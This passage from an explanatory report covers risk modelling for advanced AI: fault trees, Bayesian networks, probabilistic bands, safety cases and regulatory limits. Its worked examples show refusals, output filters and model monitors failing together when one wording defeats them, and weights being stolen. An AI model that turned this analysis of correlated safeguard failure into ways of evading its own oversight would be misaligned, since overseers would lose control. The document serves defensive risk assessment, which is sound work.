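Koessler and Schuett also excluded many methods that engineers had developed for hardware. They wrote that companies should reconsider these methods if companies began using one AI system to control another, dangerous one. Companies now use language models to monitor other models, including ones capable of serious cyberattacks, so by Koessler and Schuett's reasoning, companies should now reconsider the hardware methods.

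*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes fault trees among the tools for building scenarios. It compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. These guarantees do not depend on how likely a failure is. For example, aviation bans single failures that cause a catastrophe, and this ban applies alongside the one-in-a-billion target.

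Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but think that nobody can give strong guarantees about present models because developers train them instead of designing each part. They call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. The aviation rule, however, applies to the whole aircraft, and an AI company could adopt a version of it before anyone can prove a model safe. The company would have to show that no basic event in its tree, including "the model misbehaves", could by itself cause the top event. That requires evidence about the surrounding safeguards, but no understanding of the model's inner workings.

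Murray and colleagues start from the attacker and work forward. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance that an attacker completes every step and by the damage done. The steps form an AND gate because they all have to succeed. Jackson and colleagues describe a companion paper on cyberattacks, led by Steve Barrett (not the Barrett behind ASI-PATH). That paper takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. It found that AI helped attackers across the types of attack, in some cases mainly by letting people attack more often and in others by letting less skilled people take part.

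A hypothetical example shows why these analysts estimate more than an attack's chance of success. Suppose 100 attackers each try twice a year. Each attack must succeed at three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. Six attacks then succeed per year, causing $6 million in damage. If AI raises each of these numbers by half, about 46 attacks succeed and the damage is $68 million, more than eleven times as much. A fault tree for a single attack would show only that its chance of success had risen from 3 to 10 per cent.

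An average yearly loss doesn't show how likely an attack is to cross SB 53's threshold. An average of $68 million could come from 46 attacks a year costing $1.5 million each, or from a 7 per cent yearly chance of one attack costing about $1 billion. The analyst needs to know how likely a single very large loss is, which is the kind of question a fault tree starts from.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted PRA for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors trace risks forward from a system's features and backward from the harm. They go through a catalogue of features so that they don't rely on whichever scenarios come to mind. The catalogue has four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors then place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability.

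When evidence is thin, probability bands reflect the uncertainty better than decimals do, but combining them makes the result less precise. If three independent events each have a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, the chance that all three occur is between one in a million and one in a thousand. An assessor can keep the final band narrow by judging the whole path at once, but then loses much of the benefit of dividing it into parts.

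### An AND gate with exceptions

Jackson and several of her co-authors have also proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause. In a diagram of such a network, arrows run from each event to the events that depend on it.

The earlier invented example of the refusal and the filter shows the difference from a fault tree. In the version where one wording in 100 defeats both, the filter fails on 13.6 per cent of the requests that the model fails to refuse and on 4.0 per cent of the others. An arrow from "refusal" to "filter" represents these two numbers.

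The network can also make the gate probabilistic. Suppose an answer that gets past both safeguards is accurate enough to be dangerous only 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in 2 per cent of the cases where the filter catches an answer, a dangerous amount of it has already reached the user.

| Refusal | Filter | How often | Dangerous help, AND gate | Dangerous help, with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
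| Works | Works | 0.864 | 0 | 0 |
| Works | Fails | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | Works | 0.086 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.014 | 1 | 0.60 |

The AND gate is the special case in which the bottom row is 1 and every other row is 0. An OR gate has a 0 in the top row and a 1 in every other row. With the AND gate, the chance of dangerous help is 0.0136, nearly three times the 0.005 for independent safeguards. With the exceptions, it falls to 0.0099.

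The Bayesian network needs more inputs than the fault tree. The original AND gate needs two probabilities, the link between the safeguards adds a third, and the exceptions bring the total to seven. An event with ten possible causes would need a table of 1,024 entries, and Jackson and colleagues list this exponential growth among the method's main limitations. A standard Bayesian network, like a fault tree, cannot contain a feedback loop.

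An analyst who can name the shared cause has far fewer probabilities to estimate. Suppose one trick defeats ten safeguards that otherwise fail independently. A fault tree with the trick as its own basic event needs 11 probabilities, one for the trick and one for each safeguard. Allowing every possible link between the ten safeguards would take 1,023. The analyst can also put the trick into a Bayesian network, so deciding which links to include matters more than choosing between a fault tree and a Bayesian network.

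Bayesian networks are more clearly useful for learning from evidence. If a spot check shows that the filter missed a request, the chance that the model also failed to refuse it rises from 10 to 27 per cent. If the two safeguards were independent, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. Jackson and colleagues want to update risk estimates in this way as test results and incident reports arrive.

### Twenty-two experts and no agreed model

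Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in fields from AI safety to probabilistic risk modelling. The experts reached no consensus on which diagrams, such as fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks, suit which kinds of AI risk. If two teams model the same attack with different types of diagram, their results are difficult to compare.

Participants agreed more on the need for several models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit should be most accurate near that limit, while a model for choosing safeguards should accurately represent how each safeguard reduces the risk. Some participants also doubted that more detail would help while the data are so poor. A detailed tree can seem more accurate than it is if its results depend heavily on guesses.

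The workshop paper's comparison of proposals is not entirely independent, because its co-authors include Murray, Wisakanto and several of the people behind the Bayesian network proposal.

Participants also worried about coverage, because a team has time to model only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. For example, if a model covers 40 per cent of the real risk and correctly estimates that part at 2 per cent, the real total is 5 per cent.

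A fault tree that omits some threats gives a lower bound on the risk only if nothing else in it inflates the estimate. Leaving out a safeguard or guessing too high a probability for a basic event would inflate it. The fault tree that gave a 12.8 per cent chance of losing control, for instance, included only two barriers against misuse. Nobody can tell from the tree alone whether its missing threats outweigh its missing safeguards.

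Analysts also cannot wait for catastrophes to find out which risk model was right, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. In some trials, researchers give novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a hacking challenge. An analyst could compare the result with the probability that experts had assigned to the same step. Workshop participants also wanted analysts to record the assumption behind each input and to update it when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, not only on a fixed schedule.

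### A tree without trusted numbers

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on which safeguards help most may matter more than an accurate total. The invented example with the stolen weights is a convenient test of this idea. In its original version, the three safeguards fail together with probability 0.001, and a theft gets around all of them. Suppose we know only that the chance of a theft is between 0.0002 and 0.02.

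| Chance of theft | Total | Theft's share | Reduction from halving theft | Reduction from halving one safeguard's failure rate | Increase from losing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 17% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 50% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| 0.002 | 0.0030 | 67% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |

The total and theft's share of it are nearly useless here, because the total varies by a factor of about 17. But in every row, a theft is a single point of failure, whatever its probability, and the filter is the worst of the three safeguards to lose.

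The order of spending priorities does change at a theft probability of 0.001. Above that value, halving the chance of a theft does more good than halving the failure rate of any one safeguard, and below it the reverse is true. The company therefore needs only good evidence about whether the true value is above or below 0.001, not a precise estimate. With the uncertainty about theft used in the earlier simulation, a factor of ten either side of 0.002, there is about a 69 per cent chance that halving the theft probability is the better choice.

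Rankings can be uncertain too. If the failure rates of the refusal and the filter are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the refusal is actually more reliable than the filter, so losing it would be worse. An analyst who publishes a ranking should check how often it changes when the inputs vary, just as with a total.

Two analysts who agree on a ranking may also have used the same incomplete tree. If one wording defeats all three safeguards, the example has a second single point of failure, which varying the four original numbers would not reveal. The analysts' agreement would be stronger evidence for the ranking if each had drawn a tree before seeing the other's.

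A company can remove a weak point without knowing how likely it is to fail. For instance, it could split the key to the encrypted weights between two separately guarded systems, so that a thief has to break into both. The two break-ins would then form a cut set of order two. But if one administrator has access to both systems, that administrator's account is a new single point of failure. The company could find it by drawing the next level of the tree.

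### Finding weak points and certifying a limit

A tree can also help a company organize a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario, so they want risk models to inform safety cases, not be replaced by them. In the invented example, the minimal path sets show that the company would have to argue that the weights are secure and that, on each attempt, the refusal, the filter or the monitoring works. Attempts by outside experts to steal the weights would provide evidence for the first claim. For the second, the company would need to test all three safeguards on the same requests.

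The European code also requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold. Each minimal cut set is one such condition. A regulator would learn more from a list of these sets than from a score of "moderate", although attackers would also learn from a public version which safeguards they have to defeat. Workshop participants proposed giving different readers different levels of detail, and thought the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to share than its numbers.

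Certifying that a risk is below a limit is much more demanding. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Suppose that the limit for the invented example is 0.005 per attempt. The earlier calculations with uncertain inputs gave four figures that the company could submit:

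| Figure | Value | Below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from single best guesses | 0.0030 | Yes |
| Median of the simulated results | 0.0035 | Yes |
| Mean of the simulated results | 0.0066 | No |
| Value that 95% of the results stay below | 0.021 | No |

A regulator could specify which figure counts, so that companies can't choose the most convenient one. The code's safety margin is a reason to prefer a high figure. But all four figures are calculated from the same tree, on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, and they exclude any route that the analyst missed.

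Showing that a risk is *above* the limit takes much less evidence. Suppose testers send 1,000 realistic requests, and 11 get past all the safeguards. The testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 0.006. The company has then failed to meet the limit, regardless of the chance of a theft or how many other routes the tree leaves out.
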